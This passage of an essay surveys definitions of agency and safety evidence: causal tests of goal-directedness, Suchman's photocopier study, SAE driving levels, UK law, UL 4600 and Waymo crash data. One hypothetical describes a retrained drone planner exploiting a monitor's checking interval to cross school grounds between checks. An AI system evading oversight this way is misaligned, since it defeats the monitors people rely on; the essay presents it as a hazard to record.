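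MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a small grid world with a cliff, and it fell towards zero as they made the moves more random. They also varied the size of the target, always using the best policy for it, and the score was 37.8 for a target of one square, 16.8 for three squares and 18.9 for four. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of a goal because many policies would do it. A very reliable machine with an easy job can therefore get a low score, and an assessor would be wrong to conclude that it has no goal.

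MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers, and the later one criticises *Discovering Agents*. That paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism, and essentially the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. Its procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when the graph includes them. The later paper's score is the same for both graphs, but it only measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions observed, which MacDermott and colleagues consider its main drawback. If the cheese was always on the right, a mouse that had learned to go right would get the same score as one that followed the cheese.

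### Who chooses the variables?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables are in the graph. Their example is a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the graph | Labelled as a decision | Labelled as its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
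| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition can avoid this. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Each condition, they claim, depends on a choice that the observer has to make first:

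- The boundary around a person using a stick may or may not include the stick.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues say themselves.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a rule for excluding trivial goals.
- A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of policy does.

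Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for a machine with a stated use, because a company that has written down its system boundary and list of hazards has already fixed most of the relevant variables. Still, because agency depends on the frame, "this system is an agent" is incomplete unless the frame is specified, much as Castelfranchi and Falcone found "this system is autonomous" incomplete without specifying a matter and another party.

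### A stricter definition from the study of living things

Abel and colleagues base their conditions largely on those in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), but the original conditions are harder to meet. The system has to define its own individuality, and it isn't enough that an observer can draw a boundary around it.

Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Robots, they say, usually depend on an observer in a similar way to count as individuals. Their parts hold together, and a designer judges the whole by its performance. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Simple cell-like systems avoid this regress, they argue, because they distinguish themselves from their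 surroundings.

Their next condition is asymmetry, meaning that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Energy use alone doesn't show whether it is. A gliding bird spends very little energy because the wind carries it, but small movements of its wings determine where it goes.

Finally, the system must regulate its activity according to norms, and the full definition connects this to survival. Under that definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. ("Autonomous" here has neither the engineering sense nor the sense of moral self-government.) A cell that regulates its exchanges badly may fall apart. A thermostat does not fall apart when it lets the room drop to 15 degrees, and that temperature is wrong only by a standard that someone else set.

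The mouse is an agent by both this definition and Kenton and colleagues'. The thermostat meets neither, unless its designers are included. A reinforcement-learning process could pass the causal test and still not meet this definition, because people supply its reward, computers and electricity. The post drone would not meet it either, because its ground crew keeps it running. A drone that found its own power and repaired itself would come closer to meeting it. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living organisms, so a machine could qualify in principle.

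The permissive definitions are more useful for safety work. A recommender system can change people's opinions without maintaining itself, and an assessor who waited for a machine to meet the stricter conditions would overlook that hazard.

### Testing real systems and language models

The full causal procedure takes a lot of work even with a simulator. Suppose a graph has ten ordinary variables and ten mechanisms, each with only two settings. The simplest search observes each of the 20 in turn while setting the other 19 in every possible combination, which takes more than ten million experiments. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient search methods exist, and an assessor with one specific concern could test only the arrows relevant to it.

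Some interventions are impractical outside a simulator. Engineers can change simulated wind and retrain a small route planner overnight, but they cannot change how a million real people react to extreme content. Retraining a large model for each intervention would also be very expensive. For a thermostat, the only practical way to include the creation process may be to ask the designers what they would have done.

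The test is also hard to apply to language models. A model whose weights are fixed during use resembles the trained policy that failed the test. But a user can tell it, as they could tell a person, that its "delete" and "archive" commands have swapped functions. If the model then picks the other command, it seems to have adapted its policy. One could equally treat the message as another input and say that the fixed policy always included this response. Whether the model passes depends on what counts as a mechanism, which MacDermott and colleagues said was still an open question.

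Researchers have tested language models for goal-directedness, though without running the whole causal procedure. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes goal-directedness from ability by measuring whether a model uses the abilities it has. A model that can check a measurement but doesn't when a larger task depends on it would be less than fully goal-directed. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

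*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to an intervention because it changes the agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour was robust when the changes left the task equally difficult and when the agent had to reach intermediate goals, but it was sensitive to harder tasks and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. The study also used probes, simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

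The distraction by goal-like cues is probably the more useful finding for an assessor, because a deployed agent will meet such cues too. Both studies compare behaviour with a goal the researchers already have in mind, so they could miss a goal nobody thought of. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score can be misleadingly low for this reason. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not solve this problem, because any policy without randomness gets the maximum score when the goal can be its own actions.

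### What a verdict adds to a safety case

Suppose the post drone's company trains its route planner with a reward for fast delivery, and keeps the runtime monitor that checks the drone's position every second. In a simulator, the engineers lengthen the monitor's checking interval to five seconds and retrain the planner. The retrained planner sends the drone across a corner of the school grounds between checks.

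The training process has adapted to the way the monitor works, so the planner and the monitor are not independent safeguards. The company can add this dependence to its list of hazards. It also has a reason not to apply its flight test results to a planner retrained under different conditions, which may follow a different policy. Ordinary test flights with the original interval would not have revealed either problem.

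The test result doesn't show how often the drone will cross the school grounds or how much harm a crossing could cause. An agent may pursue a harmless goal safely, while a system that fails the test may be dangerous, like the thermostat that keeps cooling a cold house because it cannot adapt. The company still needs evidence about each hazard. If it retrains the planner after complaints about late post, it has to check again what the planner has learned to do under the new reward.

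## A photocopier study and the sociological account of agency

Tests for goal-directedness examine one system at a time and treat any person involved as part of the system's surroundings. Sociologists and anthropologists more often start with what happens between a machine and the people using it. One of the best-known studies of this kind is about a photocopier.

In the early 1980s, Xerox made copiers with more functions than many customers could work out how to use. Duguid explains in *On rereading* (2013) that this was a commercial problem because competitors' machines also had the three or four functions customers could use. Longer instructions tended to overwhelm users, and someone reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. Xerox instead tried attaching a computer that would act as an expert on the copier and guide each user through the job.

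Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), studied how people used this "expert help system". She reported the results in her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became a book in 1987. She had already spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users of the same copier without the help system. They complained that the copier was too complicated, which puzzled its designers, since even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. The users were visibly confused. Suchman was confused too, and decided she needed video recordings to find out why.

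### How the help system followed its users

The help system first asked what the originals were like and what copies the user wanted. It matched the answers to a plan and showed the steps on a screen, one display at a time. The last instruction on each display called for an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, and this action brought up the next display.

The program started from the last step and checked whether its conditions held, rather than running through the steps in order. If a condition did not hold, the program went back to the step that would satisfy it. When copying from a book, for example, the user could press "Start" only if the document handler had been raised and the document cover was closed. If both conditions still held from an earlier attempt, the program skipped the instructions for meeting them.

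This worked well for two users who found that their page was too large and started again with a reduction. The screen went straight to "Start", as they expected. Later, the same pair had made loose copies of a book's pages and wanted to turn them into two-sided copies. They still described the job as copying a bound document, because that was their overall aim, so the program displayed instructions to open the part of the copier that holds books. They lifted this part and put it down again, and one of them said, "Maybe it'll think we're done." It didn't work, although Suchman notes that opening and closing the cover inside would have. They eventually changed their answer to say that the document was not bound.

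The program compared the copier's current state with a plan and kept no history of what the users had done, which is why it succeeded the first time and failed the second.

### Four columns and a missing page

Suchman filmed people using the help system for the first time, because its designers meant people to be able to use it without an introduction. She gave them tasks that she had seen cause trouble in offices, then left them alone with the machine. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged, since two people sharing a job have to tell each other what they think is going on.

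Her transcripts have four columns. The first contains the users' talk and any other actions that the machine could not detect, and the second contains the actions it could. The third records what the machine displayed or did, and the fourth gives the designers' reason for that response. The middle two columns contain everything that passed between the users and the machine, and the outer two show how the two sides' interpretations differed.

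In this episode, shortened here, two users wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages.

| Not detectable by the machine | Detectable by the machine | Machine's response | Reason in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users apparently overlook the instruction to load all the pages | One page goes into the document handler | Shows the instruction to press "Start" | The originals are loaded |
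| One user looks around the copier for the button, and the other points to it on the screen | A user selects "Start" | Prints four copies, then shows the instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| One user asks whether it made four of the first page, and checks the screen | The page leaves the handler | Shows the instruction to remove the copies | The handler is empty |
| She holds the second page over the handler and asks whether it says to put it in yet | A page goes into the handler | Shows the instruction to remove the originals again | An original is in the handler |
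| She reads this aloud and decides that she has already done it | Nothing | No change | An original is still in the handler |

The user was now waiting for the copier to print page two, but the program would not continue until she emptied the handler. Her mistake was reasonable, because older copiers took pages one at a time. The sensors could not distinguish the first page of a longer document from a one-page document. Her question about "four of the first" would have revealed the misunderstanding to anyone nearby who knew the machine, but it is in the first column, which lists what the machine could not detect.

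Suchman calls this kind of trouble a garden path. The user doesn't notice the mistake when making it, and by the time something goes wrong, its source is hard to trace. Users can also think something has gone wrong when it hasn't. Another pair wanted five copies from a book and were alarmed when the copier produced only one. The copier had to make a single loose copy first, so they were trying to fix a job that was going correctly.

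Users made these mistakes partly because they read the machine's responses as they would read another person's. They took a new instruction as confirmation that their last action was right, and a long silence as a sign that they still had something to do. If an instruction appeared twice, they thought they should repeat the action or correct it. But the program also repeated an instruction when users had accidentally undone an earlier step. Several pairs fell into this loop by closing the whole part that holds books when the instruction was to slide a cover inside it. The screen then returned to the instruction to open that part, and one pair at first assumed that this was the next step and that they must have closed the right thing.

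Observers learned what the user intended from what she said. A designer might call these ordinary faults and say that a sensor for the number of pages would have prevented the first one. Suchman accepts that such a test is easy to imagine, but it would rely on the designer's guess about what to look for instead of on the user's talk. This matters less for a copier, which has a limited number of parts and jobs, than for a machine that operates in situations its designers never considered.

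### What plans do

The help system's design reflected the theory, common in cognitive science, that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. Its designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was also following the plan behind them. Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do.

Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain. The traveller still has to work out how the two correspond, which the map alone cannot show. Suchman makes a similar point about a shopping list, which records what to buy but not which aisles to take or how to choose between brands.

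This vagueness is often useful. The instruction to load "all" of the originals suits every user because each one knows how many pages there are. But the program could not check what "all" meant on a particular occasion, and this started the garden path. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, even closed delegation stays slightly open when a person has to carry it out.

Plans are still useful on this account. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes Suchman as saying that people make plans and refer to them, but that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there". Her recordings of a few people at a photocopier are good evidence that the machine's instructions left users a lot of work to do. The recordings could not establish her wider claim about purposeful action on their own, so that claim relies more on argument and on earlier studies of conversation.

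### Door-closers and other actors

Suchman described the machine's "situation", meaning its sensors and program, without attributing any intention to it. The French sociologist Bruno Latour went further and counted things as actors. His example, in Latour and Johnson (1988), *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans*, is an automatic door-closer. (Jim Johnson was a pen name of Latour's.)

Latour works out what a thing contributes by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without a hydraulic door closer, a building's managers could employ a porter to shut the door behind everyone, or put up a notice and hope that people obey it. The closer is more reliable, but whoever opens the door has to push hard enough to store the energy that will shut it again, which small children and frail people may not be able to do. In effect, the designer has delegated work to the device and set a requirement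 for everyone who uses the door.

For Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to a situation. This is much broader than defining agency as the capacity to act towards an end. The door-closer is an actor in Latour's sense, and so is the rock blocking the pipe, which *Discovering Agents* deliberately does not count as an agent.

Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected to this approach in their 1992 essay "Epistemological Chicken". One of their main targets was a study by Latour's colleague Michel Callon, which treated scallops in a French bay as actors alongside the fishermen and marine biologists. Collins and Yearley asked how a sociologist could know what scallops do. Sociologists who rely on the biologists add nothing about the scallops and give up their independent view of the biologists' claims, while those who don't are doing biology without the training. The same argument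 applies to the door-closer, since a hydraulic engineer can explain its workings better than a sociologist.

Callon and Latour replied that they were not attributing human intentions to scallops or doors. They wanted a vocabulary that did not settle in advance which contributions were social and which were technical, so that researchers could study how people came to draw that line. Scientists may also disagree about what a thing does while research is under way, so there may not yet be an expert account to rely on.

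The reply answers the charge of treating scallops as people, but Collins and Yearley are right that a new vocabulary provides no new evidence about hydraulics. Suchman's transcripts largely avoid this problem because their first column comes from recordings of the users and their fourth from the machine's design, so an analyst can fill in both without deciding whether a copier is an actor.

### Degrees of agency

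In *Where the action is* (2008), the German sociologist Werner Rammert proposes five levels of agency for technical objects. He wanted a position between treating machines as mere tools and treating everything as an equal actor. He uses "agency" to mean how actively an object behaves, so an object can rank high without having a goal of its own.

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer |
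| Semi-active | Does one thing by itself | Record player |
| Re-active | Adjusts through feedback | Adaptive heating system |
| Pro-active | Starts its own programs | Car stabilisation |
| Co-operative | Consists of parts that coordinate themselves | Mobile robots |

A brake can be at any of these levels. A simple mechanical brake is passive. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and adding a feedback instrument makes it re-active. The brakes on a high-speed train are pro-active because they monitor conditions and start braking themselves. If the brakes on different wheels also communicate, the system is co-operative. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's levels, this scale does not measure how much is left for a person to do. For example, a highly co-operative set of brakes could still need the train driver's approval for every action.

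Rammert thinks the language of agency adds nothing at the first two levels, or even the first three, where "operation" is good enough. It becomes useful when a system can behave in several ways, change its behaviour through interaction, and look for information to help it choose. By this standard, the copier's help system is probably near the boundary, since it reacted to sensor readings according to a fixed plan. Its users nevertheless interpreted its silences and repetitions as replies, so how people treat a machine is a separate question from how active it is.

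Rammert's account of interaction helps explain why. A twitching eye could be a wink or a nervous tic, and it becomes clear which only when the other person reacts and the first person responds. In the same way, the copier's instruction to press "Start" made loading one page look like the correct action. Rammert distinguishes this "interactivity" between people and objects from interaction between people and from "intra-activity" between technical systems.

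Rammert combines the levels with a concept of distributed agency, the view that people, machines and organisations produce an action together, so it cannot be attributed to any one of them. He asks who is really flying an Airbus that takes 240 tourists to Tenerife. The pilot and the autopilot each control the aircraft for parts of the flight, and neither would be going to Tenerife if the airline had not sold the seats. He recommends studying people, machines and organisations together, including how they coordinate. He developed the graded account with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, and they returned to it in *Technik, Handeln und Praxis* (Schulz-Schaeffer and Rammert 2019).

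People can still be answerable for an action that many people and things share in. Accident investigators, for example, can trace the contributions of a pilot, a software fault and a maintenance crew without treating them as morally alike. It is a mistake, though, to place all the blame on the person nearest the machine.

In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of her book, Suchman agrees that people and machines shape each other and produce action together, but she insists that they do so in different ways and not as equals. People imagine, build and arrange the machines, and their ideas of what an intelligent machine should be influence what they build. The photocopier constrained its users, for example, but only people could decide to install it, change its instructions or take responsibility for the result.

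### What an engineer can use

The garden path involves no fault if the system boundary includes only the copier. The sensors worked, the program met its specification, and the machine made four copies of what was in the handler, so verification could have passed at every step. The failure appears only when the boundary also includes the user and the document she wanted to copy, which makes it a matter for validation.

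Distributed agency is a reason to start with a wide boundary, but an assessor still has to limit what the analysis covers. One practical way is to ask Latour's question about each part of the task, which is who would have to do the work if that part were missing. If the answer affects a hazard, the part belongs in the analysis or among its stated assumptions.

The question also reveals work that a specification leaves out. The copier's program registered only that the user had raised the document handler. On the recording, one user struggled with the latch while her partner reread the instruction in smaller pieces, until they looked at the picture and saw that the whole unit had to lift. A trial with pairs could therefore make a machine look easier to use than it would be for someone working alone.

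An analyst can fill in Suchman's columns for other machines before they are built. For a post drone that waits for approval before each leg, the operator's button press goes in the second column, and the first column records whether the operator looked at the map, misunderstood it or was answering the telephone.

More sensors could move some information from the first column to the second. A camera might have detected where the operator was looking, and speech recognition might have picked up the question about "four of the first". The designers would still have to show that the program interpreted this information correctly. Suchman's recordings also show that a machine's response can seem helpful by coincidence. One user was asking where a part was when a picture of it appeared on the screen, but the display had changed because the copier had finished setting its control panel. Someone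 reviewing a test log that recorded only the outcome would have counted this as a helpful response.

Suchman's method cannot show how often misunderstandings happen in ordinary offices, because she chose beginners and tasks that she already knew were difficult. She also avoided a fixed coding scheme because she did not want to decide in advance which events mattered. This helped her find unexpected problems, but it makes her results hard to add up or compare with those for another machine. To show that a redesigned instruction works better, Xerox would have needed to compare it with the original in a trial with enough users to measure the difference.

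Recordings also cannot show that nothing else will go wrong. Researchers have since used video to study self-driving cars among other road users, where far more kinds of situations arise than at a copier. Engineers can use a recording to add a hazard to the safety case, such as a driver misreading a car's pause as an invitation to go first, but they need other evidence to estimate how often it will happen and how much harm it could do.

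## Definitions and safety cases for self-driving cars

Carmakers and regulators usually describe driving systems by the six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in the standard J3016. SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, first issued it in 2014. Sheridan and Verplank's levels covered a single decision, such as which valve to close, but driving can go on for hours. The 2021 edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, therefore defines the activity of driving before dividing it between person and machine.

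### Driving, fallback and conditions

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures. It does not include choosing the destination, so a car that drives to an address its passenger typed in can still perform the whole task.

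The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day, in which engineers designed it to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

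| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Restricted conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver, with limited help | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver, with limited help | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | Person, after an alert or an obvious fault | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
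| 5 | System | System | System | No, beyond what would stop a typical human driver |

Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car's automation level, because it acts only for a moment. Ordinary cruise control does not raise it either, because it holds a speed without responding to the car in front.

SAE treats its levels of driving automation as categories and rejects fractions such as 2.5. A higher level does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of level 4 for decades, and they were easier to engineer than a level 3 system for open roads in bad weather. A company has to give both the level and the operational design domain to describe a feature at levels 1 to 4 properly.

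### One car at three levels

Suppose a car can steer, control its speed and respond to other vehicles in slow motorway traffic, and can usually pull over if something goes wrong. If its maker requires the driver to watch the road and correct mistakes, the feature is at level 2. At level 3, the driver may read a newspaper but has to take over when the car signals or a tyre bursts. At level 4, the driver may fall asleep, so the maker has to be confident that the car can always reach a safe stop when it needs to. When nothing goes wrong, all three versions look the same from outside the car.

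In a similar example from SAE International, a supposed level 4 feature is really level 3 if it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. Remote advice does not change the level, because a worker who looks through the car's cameras and tells it that the object ahead is an empty bag has not taken over any of the driving.

The level depends on the duty that the design gives the person, and not on what the person does. A level 3 user who falls asleep is still responsible for the fallback. Similarly, a prototype that engineers intend for level 4 stays at level 4 during road tests with a test driver, even though that driver has to supervise it as closely as a level 2 car. (The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 also had a test driver.)

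The change of duty greatly changes the evidence an assessor needs. At level 2, the maker has to show that drivers keep watching, and Bainbridge's work on monitoring gives good reason to doubt that they do. At level 3, the maker has to show that someone who has stopped watching can take over in time. SAE expects a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after its alert, and compares the user to a person who notices a fire alarm without having monitored it. But the driver still has to work out where the other cars are. This might take ten seconds, in which a car at 60 miles per hour covers about 270 metres.

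According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish a feature's level, because the level expresses the manufacturer's intention. SAE's September 2026 revision of the standard has new short descriptions that state the person's duty. Level 2, for example, is now driver support with "continual driver supervision necessary". SAE also states in the revision that the document is not a safety standard. "Level 4" is therefore a claim about what the person and the car each have to do, and the manufacturer still has to show that the car can do its part.

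### Why SAE avoids "autonomous"

The 2021 edition of J3016 does not use "autonomous" for driving automation, for several reasons. Robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. It later came to cover everything a system does, not only its decisions, until it meant little more than "automated". People now disagree about whether it covers only level 5 or every level, and some US state laws apply it roughly from level 3 upwards.

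Calling a car "autonomous" also hides its dependence on others. A car that needs data from roadside equipment or a remote service for an important function is "cooperative" in SAE's terms, even if nobody is driving it. This is close to Castelfranchi's point that a machine can be autonomous from one party and dependent on another. Finally, lawyers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, which even the most advanced driving system lacks because it follows its algorithms and its users' commands.

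SAE International also advises against "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars whose driver is idle, and cars that do any part of the driving. It discourages "automated vehicle" too, since one car can have features at several levels of automation and a person may drive it when none of them is in use.

Some researchers want to keep "autonomy" and add a second scale. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of vehicle agency, meaning how well a vehicle can interpret goals, reason about alternatives and deal with people and other systems. A person could be driving a vehicle at any of these levels. Basic cruise control is at level 0. A car that can interpret the request "take me to a quiet place" is at level 2, and one that arranges its own repairs and warns the city about damaged roads is at level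 4.

In one scenario from Yu and colleagues, a passenger has a heart attack in a self-driving car. A car at SAE level 4 might meet every part of the level's definition while carrying the passenger smoothly to the original destination. Yu and colleagues offer their own levels as an illustration and do not test them, but the example shows a hazard that SAE's definition of the driving task leaves out.

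### The legal test in Great Britain

Lawmakers in Great Britain kept the term "autonomous." Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. This is autonomy in the engineering sense, and here it means independence from a person ready to step in.

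The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the two parts of the Act's self-driving test. The designers must intend a feature of the vehicle to let it travel autonomously, and the feature must be capable of making it do so safely and legally. SAE's classification depends only on the designers' intention, so a badly made level 4 system is still level 4, though it should not pass the Act's test.

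The SAE levels and the Act also treat supervision differently. A level 2 car cannot pass the legal test however well it drives, because somebody has to watch it. A level 4 prototype with a test driver keeps its SAE level, but it is not travelling autonomously under the Act while the driver is watching in order to intervene.

The Act leaves the standard for "safely" to a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. It contains ten principles, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. As of October 2026, the Act is law but the principles are still a draft. The minister Simon Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation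 on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that it would receive the final statement for approval in 2027. A summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) puts the full regulatory framework in late 2027.

The draft describes driving behaviour and sets no maximum crash rate. It covers vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Further principles, such as keeping within the limits of the vehicle's authorisation, apply only to automated vehicles. The government assumes that roads will become safer if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do. That seems plausible, but it will need checking against crash records.

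"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average", because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is also vague, and many respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a clearer definition. In that consultation, 56% supported the standard and 39% opposed it. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, a driver good enough to qualify for training as a driving examiner.

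The draft principles do not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which is when a level 3 system is likely to have the most trouble. *Automated vehicles* leaves this to other parts of the framework.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which produces vehicle rules for many countries, has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems that uses the same careful and competent standard. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, an evaluation of their test methods, monitoring of cars in service, and a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. In June 2026 the UK government said the regulation had not yet been adopted, and expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

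The United States is at an earlier stage. *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports that the national road safety regulator has started a three-year, $5 million project to gather data and create a performance standard.

### What a UL 4600 safety case must contain

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, gives companies a detailed guide to the safety case. Its full title, *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, includes the word "autonomous", which SAE avoids. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a company to state what "acceptably safe" means for its vehicle and then to argue, with evidence, that the vehicle meets that definition. It does not prescribe a sensor, a type of software or a number of test miles.

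The case has to cover much more than driving on a normal day:

- the operational design domain, and what the car does when it leaves it;
- the hazards, the risk from each, and how the design reduces it;
- the software that perceives, predicts and plans, including any machine learning and its training data;
- passengers, pedestrians, other drivers, maintenance staff, and people who misuse the car;
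- the tests and simulations, with reasons for trusting the tools behind them;
- maintenance, updates and the rest of the vehicle's life;
- measurements in service that could show that the argument is wrong.

UL 4600 lists things that engineers have forgotten before. The company must consider each relevant entry and explain either how it deals with the problem or why the entry does not apply. For example, replacing a windscreen might leave a camera pointing two degrees too low. The company could require recalibration, but it would then need evidence that garages do it properly.

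Suppose the safety case claims that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop, and the argument assumes at most one late detection in 100,000 encounters (an invented number). Once the cars are on the road, the company measures how often detections are late. If the rate is one in 20,000 encounters, part of the argument is false, and the company has to correct it even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600 calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator.

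An assessor independent of the team that built the safety case also has to review it. But the standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to the company and its regulators, so two companies could both conform while aiming for different levels of safety. The lists also record what people have already thought of, so an assessor can use them to check for known omissions but not to prove that the hazard list is complete.

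### Proof by mileage

A simpler proposal is to test self-driving cars on the road and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles this test would require. In 2013, about 1.09 people died in US traffic per 100 million miles driven.

If an automated fleet's rate is *r*, and the chance of a death is the same on every mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is approximately:

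P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

As with the post drone's 200 test flights, 95% confidence means that a fleet that only matched the human rate would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* = 3.0, so *n* is 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

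Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so assessing their rates takes fewer miles of driving. Estimating any of these rates precisely takes many more miles than showing that it is below a given limit by driving without any such event.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event, to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate a rate of this size within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
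| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The figure of 275 million miles is also optimistic. A fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers has an expected 1.5 deaths over that distance, so its chance of having no deaths and passing the test is only e^(−1.5), or 22%. After one death, the required distance grows to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change, but companies update their software often. An assessor has to decide as part of the safety case how much of the old mileage still counts after an update, because the formula doesn't cover this.

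### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its record is the most substantial evidence of this kind so far. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers driving up to January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from federally required reports, and the mileage comes from the company. The human benchmarks come from police crash records for the same areas and for similar vehicles and roads.

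Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than in the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%). *Automated vehicles* also cites reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

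Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, also found fewer insurance claims than they would have expected from human drivers. Over 25.3 million self-driving miles, there were nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78, and two bodily injury claims, compared with an expected 26. The reductions were almost as large when the comparison was limited to people driving recent car models, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

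Waymo employees wrote the crash study and took part in the insurance study, which is a reason to want independent replication. The human benchmark is also uncertain because police never hear about many crashes. Kusano and colleagues raised the human injury rate to account for this, using a federal estimate that records miss 32% of injury crashes. If that correction is too large, the comparison overstates Waymo's advantage, though only slightly for the largest effects. Removing the correction entirely would change the 96% reduction to about 94%.

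A bigger problem, at least for British regulators, is that the benchmark includes the drunk and distracted drivers whom the "careful and competent" standard leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that careful and competent drivers have half as many serious crashes as the average. Waymo's 85% reduction would shrink to 70%, and the interval would run from 98% fewer crashes to 22% more. The data from 56.7 million miles would be encouraging but would not show whether Waymo met the standard for serious crashes.

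Waymo's safety page later reported 127 million miles of driving up to September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a count of zero or one would not reveal much about fatal risk. The count also depends on whether it includes all deaths in crashes involving Waymo vehicles or only those Waymo caused. Only the broader count would include the death in a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

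The evidence for fewer injuries is strong, in my reading of these studies' intervals — 

but it is evidence about Waymo alone. It cannot vouch for other operators such as Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

### Yielding, waving and waiting

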